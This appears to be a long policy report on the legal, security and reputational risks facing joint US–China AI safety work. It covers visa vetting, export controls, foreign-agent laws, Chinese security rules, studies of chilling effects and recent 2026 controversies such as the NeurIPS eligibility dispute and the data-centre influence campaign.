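Britain vets some foreign students and researchers by subject through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Universities tell applicants if their course is sensitive, and the applicants send the Foreign Office details of their past studies and planned research. Without its approval, they cannot get a visa for the course. In September 2020 the government extended the scheme from weapons of mass destruction to advanced conventional military technology, which brought in postgraduate work on AI. It added researchers in 2021. Americans and EU citizens are exempt, so a Chinese doctoral student working on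 AI safety needs approval but an American one does not. People visiting only to attend a workshop probably don't need approval.

### The Entity List and technical knowledge

American researchers can lawfully talk to people at an organisation on the Entity List. US export rules do not cover published work or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish, but they cover much unpublished software and technical knowledge. An American generally needs a licence to send any of this unpublished material to a listed organisation, and officials often refuse it.

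Several listed organisations matter for AI safety. 80,000 Hours names Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and warns that a job at one of them could later make it harder to get a US clearance or work on a sensitive joint project. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the list. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, the Chinese network that deals with foreign AI safety institutes. An American institute could therefore lawfully meet with the network and still need a licence to email an unpublished test to one of its members.

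US controls on sharing knowledge with foreign nationals apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in Boston shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. The rule depends on the colleague's citizenship, but it does not apply to permanent US residents. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

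A lawyer could check the workshop on testing AI models fairly quickly. The first step is to ask whether the software is already public, and most of the agenda would pass there. For anything unpublished, the lawyer would check whether the rules control it for China, who will see it, and whether any of those people work for a listed organisation. Unpublished tools for testing cyberattacks need more care, because the United States controls some software for breaking into computers. Holding the workshop in Singapore would not avoid these controls, since showing the software to Chinese guests there would also count as an export.

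### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, interpreted US restrictions too broadly and set off a boycott. The San Diego foundation that runs the conference must follow US sanctions. On 23 March it published a handbook that linked to a large government database of restricted organisations, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Readers took this to mean that Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations could no longer submit papers. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans at the previous conference.

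US lists impose different restrictions. The Entity List restricts exports. The Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) forbids almost all dealings, including services, and the NeurIPS Foundation counts reviewing and publishing a paper as services. *Institutional Eligibility*, its corrected policy, excludes only SDNs and anyone the foundation reasonably believes to represent or be affiliated with them. Even the corrected page wrongly attributes the SDN list to the State Department, which suggests how hard these rules are for scientists to follow.

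The organisers reversed the ban after four days. In an apology on the conference website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed "miscommunication" between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal duties.

By then the China Computer Federation, a professional body, had called for a boycott. On 27 March, a few hours before the reversal, the China Association for Science and Technology, a much larger official body, stopped funding trips to the conference. In its *Statement* (2026), it also refused to count accepted papers as representative achievements when scientists apply for its projects, though it would still recognise the papers' academic influence if Chinese societies had evaluated them fairly.

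The association kept to its position after the apology. A Chinese scientist told The Wire China in April that many colleagues had decided not to submit, in case doing so looked "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. The Chinese penalty was still discouraging people weeks after the American legal error that prompted it, which had lasted four days. It is unclear how many stayed away. The break was not complete, as the 2026 organising committee still included people from Peking University and Ant Group.

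### Foreign-agent registration

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. The law requires people to disclose work for foreigners but does not ban it. ICNL (2026), a legal group that advises nonprofits and campaigns to narrow the law, breaks the test into four parts, and someone has to register only if all four hold.

1. **There is a foreign principal.** This can be a government, but also a foreign university, a company or a private person abroad.
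2. **Someone acts as its agent.** Acting at its "request" can be enough, as can doing so for an intermediary that a foreign principal finances "in major part". The Act defines neither phrase.
3. **The agent does covered work in the United States.** This includes trying to influence officials or the public on policy, advising the principal about American policy, and handing out money or other things of value for it.
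4. **No exemption applies.** There is one for academic and scientific work, but under the department's regulations people lose it if they engage in political activities.

The Chinese university in the workshop example is a foreign principal, so the American think tank would want to show that it is acting on its own behalf. In a March 2024 opinion, the Justice Department said a US nonprofit with a foreign grant did not have to register, because the work served the nonprofit's own objectives and the funder did not significantly influence the work.

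Seven months later, the department issued a less reassuring opinion. It told a US nonprofit to register because it had organised a conference abroad with a private foreign research institute and paid for Americans to travel there, according to ICNL's *Reforming the Foreign Agents Registration Act to Protect U.S. Nonprofits* (2026). The department treated the travel money as a thing of value that the nonprofit was distributing. That arrangement is uncomfortably similar to a workshop in Singapore. Such opinions generally do not bind the department in other cases, and small differences in who asked whom for what could change the result. Still, the organisers should have a lawyer review their plan before they pay for the Americans' travel.

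They can also reduce the risk by how they set up the meeting. Each side could choose its own speakers and pay its own way. The think tank should record why it wanted the workshop. It should not write that it is acting "on behalf of" or "at the request of" the university unless that is true, because even a phrase meant to be friendly in an invitation could become evidence.

Registering costs $305, plus $305 for each update, due every six months. Staff who do the covered work file their own forms, and materials must carry a notice that the organisation is distributing them for a foreign principal. The public label would hurt a think tank far more than the fee. Deliberately failing to register is punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

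Section 951 of the federal criminal code is a separate, narrower law with harsher penalties. It covers people who agree to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general, and carries a sentence of up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors mostly use it for conduct that resembles spying. The law doesn't require political activity, so collecting technical information for a Chinese ministry could be enough.

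Britain started its own registration scheme in July 2025. It requires people to register when a foreign state directs them to influence British politics, and imposes much wider duties on people working for states on a special list. The list initially included Russia and Iran but not China.

### The Justice Department's notice of September 2026

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a press release reminding people that acting for a foreign power without disclosing it can lead to civil and criminal penalties. The department addressed both US citizens and foreigners, and asked the public to report suspected unregistered agents. *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes a passage about foreign governments that use "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding, or other deceptive activities"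 to influence public debate illegally. The press release created no new legal duty.

The argument is about how far the department thinks those laws already reach. In *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, Klippenstein (2026) took the notice as a threat to ordinary Americans who oppose AI or data centres. He pointed to its warning about people who "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including at demonstrations, and to its timing, two days after Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark. In June the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the department to investigate Chinese influence on the same subject and complained that it had charged nobody.

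Klippenstein accepts that the notice named no specific protest, and his account of what it requires goes further than the statutes. An American who wants AI development to slow down may share a goal with Beijing, but she becomes its agent only if she acts for it, and under section 951 only if she agrees to its direction or control. This distinction is least clear under FARA, which does not define "request". If a Chinese professor asks an American colleague to explain a joint proposal to a senator's staff, and she does, a prosecutor could argue that she acted at his request. She would answer that the proposal was also hers and would probably win, but she might need a lawyer.

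Lawyers who follow these laws took the notice seriously but read it less broadly than Klippenstein did. Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, called it "unusual". Wiley thought it might precede more prosecutions. Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, also saw an increasingly aggressive approach.

The department's approach to FARA had been inconsistent for some time. Between 1966 and 2016 it brought only seven criminal cases under the act, according to a speech by Adam Hickey, then a senior official in its national security division. Cases multiplied after the 2016 election. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal charges to conduct that resembled traditional espionage. In September 2025 Trump told terrorism investigators to look for possible FARA violations at nonprofits with close foreign ties. New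 rules are also coming, but they may not help think tanks much. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) quotes the department's plan to widen exemptions that companies and law firms rely on. But Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach* describes continued efforts to narrow key exemptions.

Recent cases involve conduct quite different from an open workshop. In 2024 prosecutors charged Sue Mi Terry, a think-tank scholar who had worked at the CIA and the White House, alleging that she gave South Korean intelligence officers access and advocacy in return for handbags, meals and money for her think tank (Mayer Brown, 2024). The Justice Department later agreed to halt the prosecution, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. Terry was charged even though South Korea is an American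 ally.

The case that should worry campaigners most involves Russia. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of four activists for conspiring to act as Russian agents, even though they had been acquitted at trial of being agents. They received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), published in The Militant, a socialist weekly that opposes the convictions, presents this as a FARA case, but the charges were brought under section 951.

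In a criminal FARA case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew she was breaking the law, which a Heritage Foundation lawyer told Fox News was "a very high standard". Section 951 does not require this. The notice probably changed the chance of conviction very little for organisers who act independently and openly, but it raised the chance that a stranger will report them.

### China's rules

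Chinese law gives officials even more discretion, and a foreign partner will seldom see how they use it.

| Chinese rule | What it means for joint AI work | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law | Passing a foreigner documents or data that bear on national security can count as spying, even without a secrecy stamp | Widened in July 2023 |
| State Secrets Law | People with access to secrets need permission to travel, and can face limits after they leave the job | Widened in May 2024, with new duties to protect "work secrets" |
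| Law on overseas NGOs | A foreign think tank needs a registered office or a Chinese partner that files each temporary activity with the police | Largely the same since 2017 |
| Data-export rules | Sending "important data" abroad requires a government security assessment | Eased in March 2024 |
| Sanctions on foreign researchers | A travel ban and a ban on dealings with China | Partly lifted for politicians in 2025 and 2026 |

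The counter-espionage law is the hardest to plan around. Its phrase "national security and interests" has no clear limits, so a Chinese engineer cannot be sure whether it covers an unpublished result about a model's weaknesses. The 2023 revision also let investigators inspect electronic devices and stop suspects from leaving the country. In the months around the revision, police raided foreign consultancies, and a large Chinese academic database cut off access for some foreign universities. In response, a cautious host might approve only slides that repeat published papers.

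The rules for foreign nonprofits are easier to follow, and they treat universities differently from think tanks. The police filing for a think tank's event is normally due at least 15 days beforehand. Foreign schools and scientific research institutes can use separate rules on academic exchange. An American university might therefore find it simpler than a think tank would to hold a workshop in Beijing, and the organisers could ask a university to be the formal partner.

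China's data rules have become less restrictive for organisers. Since March 2024, data from academic cooperation can leave the country without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or important data. Test questions and a downloadable model's answers should normally qualify, but records of real users' conversations would not.

Travel restrictions are less clear, because China has published no general rule for AI staff. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. A March 2026 summary of press reports, ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), adds that Beijing had reportedly stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving. Meta was trying to buy Manus, so the aim may have been more to keep the company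 Chinese than to limit scientific exchange. Concordia AI's delegation reached San Francisco seven months later. People at companies with valuable technology are probably more likely to be refused travel than safety researchers at universities. More than six months of study abroad can also disqualify a Chinese applicant from certain police jobs.

China has punished institutes for their research too. In March 2021 it responded to Western sanctions over Xinjiang with sanctions of its own. Its targets included the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours calls Europe's leading think tank on China. The sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business with it. China lifted its restrictions on members of the European Parliament in April 2025 and on serving British parliamentarians in January 2026, but neither step covered the institute. Unlike the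 politicians, researchers mostly have no government to bargain for them.

Beijing has also used newer tools. In October 2025 it put TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes apart Chinese chips and publishes what it finds, on a list that bars Chinese organisations from sharing information with the company. An analyst who writes critically about Chinese AI could reasonably see this as a warning.

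### What studies of chilling effects have found

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity for fear of investigation or attack. This can happen even when prosecutions are rare. For example, a researcher might expect a workshop to benefit her career by 1 point and an investigation to harm it by 200. If she puts the chance of an investigation at one in 100, her expected loss is 2 points, which outweighs the benefit, so she stays at home. If clearer rules cut the chance to one in 1,000, her expected loss falls to 0.2 points and she attends.

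The best-known survey is *Caught in the crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2023). Its 1,304 respondents, surveyed between December 2021 and March 2022, were scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them, most often because they feared making a mistake on the forms. Engineers and computer scientists were among the more worried.

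Those numbers are large, but frightened people may have been more willing to answer. The survey had no comparison group of other scientists, who also complain about grant paperwork. It also took place at the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to February 2022. The survey is good evidence that fear was widespread at that time, but weaker evidence of how many people changed their behaviour.

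A second study, by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, comes closer to measuring cause and effect. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US government medical research, pressed universities to investigate scientists with undisclosed foreign ties. *Science* reported in 2023 that NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs. The study compared US life scientists who had previously collaborated with researchers in China to those who had collaborated with researchers in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others. The decline was clearer in citations than in the number of papers.

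The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all internationally minded scientists equally, such as a general fall in travel, but not of things that affected work with China in particular, such as its borders staying closed longer than most during the pandemic. The study covers medicine and biology, where laboratories share samples and depend heavily on one funder, NIH. An AI researcher who works on a laptop and is paid by a company depends less on NIH.

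Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied the Chinese side of these partnerships. They compared researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the quality of the first group's publications fell after the China Initiative began. Because the two studies start from different countries and find losses in the same years, they are better evidence together than either is alone.

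The evidence on AI itself is mostly correlational. Marina Zhang, of the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the share of international papers in machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less work between the two countries. It treats this as a sign of political tension, but the same years included the pandemic. The share can also fall while the number of joint papers rises. If joint papers grow from 1,000 to 1,200 while all papers grow from 10,000 to 20,000, the share drops from 10 to 6 percent, even if nobody has been deterred from collaborating. Chinese output has grown about that fast in some places. The Association for Computing Machinery says authors based in China led 40 percent of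 the articles it published last year, double the share in 2020.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) compares actual collaboration between countries with the level expected from each country's output. China and the US worked together less than expected, and the gap grew between 2000 and 2021. Much of that period came before the China Initiative, so recent American enforcement cannot be the whole explanation. Chinese universities were also improving, and their researchers needed American partners less. Over the same years, Britain and Germany moved closer to the US and away from China, while Japan, Canada and France moved closer to both.

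This is consistent with the finding by Bucknall and colleagues that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. For example, if China produced 40 percent of the world's AI papers outside the US but supplied 25 percent of Americans' foreign co-authors, it could be their largest partner and still be well below the 40 percent expected from its output.

Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe, and that his department now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Publication counts don't capture talks that people decide not to give, so the published studies may understate the effect on dialogue even if they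 overstate the effect on papers.

### The security case and the critics' case

Governments can cite real thefts. On 24 November 2026 a federal jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of stealing trade secrets from American companies, violating sanctions on Iran and other crimes (Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). A week later prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen, whom border officers had encountered at Detroit's airport in September, with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and lying to federal agents (Department of Justice, *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent*, 2026). Those charges have not been proven. The government's best argument for restrictions is that stolen knowledge cannot be given back. Refusing a visa is a crude measure, but it can prevent a theft, while a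 trial comes years afterwards.

Critics argue that these measures target the wrong people. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 China Initiative cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. Many cases against academics concerned information given on forms rather than theft. Critics also argue that both countries lose valuable research. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues found in 2024 that AI research by American and Chinese scientists together has more impact than either country's work alone, though this may be because the best scientists are the most likely to find a partner abroad.

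People disagree about visa screening partly because it can turn away many honest applicants for each spy it stops. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants intend to pass on secrets, and screening stops 80 percent of them but wrongly refuses 5 percent of everyone else. Officials would stop 16 spies and turn away 499 honest people, so about 3 percent of refusals would be correct. A security official could still think this worthwhile if one of the 16 would have stolen a leading model's weights, while a university that lost 499 students would see it differently. Neither knows how many applicants are actually spies or how accurate the screening is.

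The critics have a much stronger case against vague rules than against screening itself. Huawei's trade-secret convictions are a good reason to guard unpublished chip designs, but they don't justify leaving "request" undefined in FARA or not telling Chinese students which universities would disqualify them from a visa. Publishing those names would reveal some of what the US government knows to the Chinese government, but it would also let honest applicants check before they apply, and perhaps choose a different university in the first place.

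## How association with China damages a reputation

Reputational spillover is damage to the standing of one person or group caused by the conduct of, or accusations against, another. A researcher who obeys every law on contact with China can still lose a job or a grant if an employer or funder worries about how the connection looks, even without proof that she did anything wrong.

### How the damage spreads

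The damage usually spreads in five steps.

1. **A link exists.** It may be a grant, a meeting, a joint paper or someone's nationality.
2. **Someone publicises it.** This could be a reporter, a rival or a campaigner.
3. **Officials or rivals repeat it.** A senator's letter is news in itself, so journalists can report it without checking the original claim.
4. **Partners and funders withdraw.** They may believe the accused and still leave, because staying means answering questions from their own boards.
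5. **Others avoid similar links.** Nobody has accused these people of anything.

Few links with China get past the first step toward reputational damage, but a small risk to each project can add up to a large one for the field. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a joint project has a 5 percent chance of a public attack in a given year. Officials take up 20 percent of attacks, and a funder leaves in half of those cases. Each project then has a 0.5 percent chance of losing a funder that year (0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5). If 40 such projects face independent risks, the chance that at least one loses a funder is about 18 percent. If the other 39 cancel their meetings in response, most of the harm falls on people who were not named in the attack.

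Scandals in science have measurably harmed researchers by association. In *Retractions* (2015), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied more than 1,100 retracted papers and found that, after the retractions, earlier papers on closely related subjects received 5 to 10 percent fewer citations than comparable papers on other subjects. Some of that caution was probably sensible, since a bad result can undermine work built on it, but it also hurt researchers who had done nothing wrong.

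China–West AI policy work is especially vulnerable to guilt by association because the same few people are involved in many of its projects. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, helped lead the first Singapore Consensus, so an attack on him can also damage the reputations of the dozens of Western scientists associated with it.

### The campaign over data centres

Many Americans dislike data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models, because of their effect on electricity bills and water supplies. About seven in ten oppose building them nearby, according to a Gallup poll cited in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. In 2026 some Republicans argued that China was partly responsible for this opposition.

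Most of them relied on *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin. It describes three channels of influence. Chinese and Russian state media run critical stories about American data centres under their own names. Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai, funds left-wing US nonprofits that oppose data centres and chip controls. Foundations tied to foreign billionaires, chiefly Swiss and British, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, used to advise Bessent and before that worked for a company that builds AI infrastructure. His background is a reason to check his claims, but doesn't make them wrong.

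Better evidence of covert activity came three weeks later, in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The company had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, which OpenAI describes in *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), asked in Chinese for social media posts in the voices of ordinary Americans. OpenAI could see these requests, which outsiders rarely can. Covert Chinese accounts had already posed as Texans in 2022 to oppose rare earth plants, according to FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. But the 2026 posts do not seem to have worked, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

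On the day OpenAI's report came out, Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. Six House members made a broader request in a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). In September two House chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, wrote to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. ICNL's *Letter to IRS to investigate and revoke tax exempt status* summarises the letter.

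| Date in 2026 | From | Request | Main evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Senator Cotton | Investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centres | Bitcoin Policy Institute, a 2023 New York Times investigation of Singham |
| 21 July | Six House members | Check whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents | Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI, Fox News |
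| 23 September | Smith and Moolenaar | Check whether nonprofits broke the conditions of their tax exemption by "peddling disinformation" on data centres | Bitcoin Policy Institute, OpenAI |

The three letters rest largely on the same two reports, so the evidence has grown less than it appears to have. The campaign continued on 3 December, when Pat Fallon, who had signed the July letter, asked for another investigation, this time over a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann (2026), in *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*).

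Some claims became stronger as people repeated them. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says that police in Delhi, in a case about an Indian news site, accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Cotton's letter presents this accusation as a finding, saying that "various investigations have found" it to be true. The description of the donors also changed. NOTUS describes the report as tracing billions to "Swiss, British and Chinese billionaires", although Singham is American.

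The $2 billion figure is also easy to misread because it covers donations for every cause. The Bitcoin Policy Institute also cites a narrower count, in which 12 groups opposing data centres had received about $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about 2 percent of the larger figure, and it was not necessarily for work on data centres.

There is good evidence that Chinese state media criticised American data centres, that Singham funded groups that oppose them, and that covert accounts existed. The public evidence that Beijing directs the American groups is much weaker. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself leaves investigators to establish whether the three channels it describes coordinate. When Cotton wrote, prosecutors had charged no group in Singham's network with failing to register as a foreign agent. The July letter cites a Fox News report that the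 Justice Department had since opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding.

Smith told NOTUS that he had "tracked down Chinese money" in nonprofits that organise protests. Three groups he had singled out, BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum, did not immediately respond to NOTUS's request for comment. In 2021, The People's Forum publicly defended its funding, describing Singham as "a Marxist comrade" who had given away most of his wealth.

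Others have answered the broader charge. Lindsay Owens, who runs a left-leaning think tank, told NOTUS that blaming nonprofits for a mass movement was "a conspiracy theory and nothing else". The China technology scholar Samm Sacks thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting complaints Americans already had, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, reported that Republicans head 55 percent of the opposition, which would be unusual for a Marxist project.

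The campaign has mostly left American AI safety groups alone. Neither Cotton's letter nor the July letter names a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, and ICNL's summary of the September letter names only a small socialist party. The Bitcoin Policy Institute criticises the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, for publishing a guide to stopping data centres, but doesn't claim that AI Now took Chinese money.

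But the July letter's request covers anyone who campaigns on AI infrastructure or export controls. Read literally, it would include think tanks that want *tighter* controls on China. Cotton and the Bitcoin Policy Institute also both cite a public discussion of "the existential threat of AI" as an example of Chinese influence.

### Why people confuse lawful and unlawful contact

A covert agent and an honest campaigner can want the same thing. The Bitcoin Policy Institute argues that the "convergence on a single policy outcome" of the three channels it describes is already clear, even if they don't coordinate. But a family in Virginia and a broadcaster in Beijing can both oppose a data centre without having heard of each other.

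Arguments from timing have the same problem. In December 2025 more than 230 groups signed a letter calling for a national halt to new data centres. 107 days later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one. The Bitcoin Policy Institute regards this speed as typical of coordinated advocacy. The advocacy probably was coordinated, since people write such letters to get a bill, but that would be true with or without foreign help.

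Lawful links are also easier to find than unlawful ones. Someone who takes secret payments from a foreign government tries to leave no record, but critics can quote a foundation's published grants. The Bitcoin Policy Institute used published grant lists and tax filings for this reason, and says of the whole story that "none of this is hidden". Readers who see the word "foreign" beside a dollar figure may not notice that the transaction was legal and public.

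Vague terms such as "linked to" add to the damage because they can describe an employee of a Chinese ministry, a professor at a state university or someone who once shared a stage with that professor. Such accusations are hard to answer because intelligence agencies seldom publish their evidence and the accused cannot prove that nothing happened.

### Two receptions for Chinese experts

On 29 April 2026 Sanders hosted the public discussion that Cotton later cited. Two of the four panellists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, were Chinese. Zeng is a scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Xue called the US–China AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation.

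Attacks on Bernie Sanders's panel with Chinese AI experts began before it took place. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* also named Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was due to take part. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* presented the panel as collaboration with people close to the Communist Party. Bessent compared it to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice, but was discussing AI with Chinese officials himself five months later.

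Some of the criticism was fair, because Xue has an official advisory role that an audience in the US Capitol ought to know about. The timing also helped the critics. Sanders had introduced his bill the previous month, so they could say he had invited Chinese experts to help slow American AI. Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Xue and Zeng did not respond to Nomani's questions for *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (2026).

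In his letter, Cotton then also criticized Xue's university, calling Tsinghua "a crown jewel of China's Military-Civil Fusion strategy". The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was unrelated to the panel, but a hostile reporter could now use the same phrase against it.

Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI in October had a much quieter reception. Maxwell reports that Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing group, and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng said their discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley and events around the UN General Assembly. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the US agreed to do the same.

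Critics could have attacked that agenda as easily as they attacked the Sanders panel. Maxwell's article mentions no criticism of the visit from officials or rival companies, although Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Google DeepMind has also taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

Several things could explain the difference. OpenAI was not promoting a bill. Its visit was private, and the public learned of it a month later. The September agreement between Trump and Xi had made such conversations look more normal. OpenAI had also exposed covert Chinese accounts in June, so it would have been hard to portray as naive about Beijing. Two cases are too few to show which of these mattered most, and the visit could still attract criticism.

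### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the world's leading maker of AI chips, briefly lost his job in November 2026 over a spying allegation. The news agency AFP describes the events in *AI and spies* (2026). On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed had passed information about Huang to Beijing. On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into Huang's relationship with a business executive. He resigned on 12 November, but by 23 November AFP was describing him as "newly-reinstated".

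The central allegation remains unproven. China's foreign ministry called it "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. AFP reported in December that Huang denied giving away secrets and said he had not believed the executive was a spy. *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China* (Mollman, 2026) found no public evidence that Huang had knowingly acted for China. Megaspeed says it is investigating whether it complied with export controls and will work with the US government.

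The Megaspeed affair affected many people who had no part in it. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 8 percent, which wiped out about $300 billion, including the savings of people who had never heard of Megaspeed. *What we know* (2026) reports that Nvidia and Huang soon faced a lawsuit. The scandal probably hastened the chip limits that followed, which also applied to data centres unconnected with Megaspeed.

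The affair probably also hurt people who agree with Huang about trade. He has argued for years that American companies should be able to sell chips in China. Mollman notes that the affair drew new attention to this position, but that the order of events does not show the executive influenced it. An economist who reached the same view independently might now hesitate to express it. AsiaOne's *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026) reported that the affair had intensified the argument in Washington over chip sales.

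There is no public sign that the suspicion spread to people who work on AI safety with Chinese colleagues. News of Concordia's visit to OpenAI came out six days after Huang resigned and caused little fuss. But if a laboratory quietly decided not to invite a Chinese speaker that month, no newspaper would have reported it. The affair added to mistrust in Beijing, which accused Washington of using the spying claims as an excuse for a technological "blockade".

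### Suspicion in China

Chinese scholars can also seem too close to the West. Chinese legislators don't publish letters asking prosecutors to investigate people who work on AI safety, so it is hard to say how often this harms them. The clearest recent sign is that some Chinese scientists have been reluctant to submit papers to NeurIPS after the boycott.

In 2023, however, contact with the West seems to have helped. Carnegie Endowment research found that prominent Chinese scientists made AI safety a more legitimate concern in Chinese policy by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the statement on extinction risk, although economic growth remained the higher priority. Foreign recognition can raise a scholar's standing at home while relations with the West are tolerable, but it could become a liability if relations worsen.

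Some scholars may protect themselves at home in ways that hurt them abroad. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, the state-run Global Times has published Zeng on AI risk and governance at least four times since 2023. The institute concludes that he and Xue are not independent academics. The same articles could reassure an official in Beijing that Zeng's foreign contacts are respectable. Similarly, if an American criticises Beijing during a panel to show her independence, her Chinese colleague may find it harder to appear with her again.

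### The human-rights objection

Some critics worry more about making a repressive government look respectable than about stolen secrets. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, asks why advocates of democracy and privacy did not object when Sanders hosted Xue and Zeng. On this view, a government that uses AI to watch and censor its own people should not appear in the US Capitol as an adviser on responsible AI use.

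One reply is that talking to a government does not mean approving of it. The United States negotiated nuclear limits with the Soviet Union while protesting against its treatment of dissidents. This argument is a good defence of talks about avoiding disasters, but it is less convincing for a signing ceremony with logos and photographs, which might give a Chinese institution little except prestige.

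It also doesn't answer concerns about technical help. A method that makes a model reliably refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen could also make it refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Western researchers may still decide that preventing help with pathogens is worth the risk of aiding censorship, but they should consider that risk before they share the method.

The organisers of the invented workshop on testing AI models could easily reduce this risk. They could choose an exercise that would not help a censor much, such as defining a serious AI incident. They could also check whether the Chinese participants' laboratory sells surveillance tools to the police. Such sales would be a better reason to exclude the laboratory than its state funding. A critic might still object to any public event with a Chinese state university. That is a reasonable moral position,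 but following it would exclude most of the Chinese experts whose advice reaches officials.

### What refusing contact costs

Refusing all contact can also damage a group's credibility, particularly if the group wants AI development to slow down. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) describes employees at leading American laboratories asking Washington to help set the pace while Chinese companies narrowed the gap. Anyone who proposes a slowdown will hear that China would pull ahead. Someone who has never discussed the matter with a Chinese developer can answer only from published documents. An answer from Concordia would give an American researcher something to check, though it would not settle the question either.

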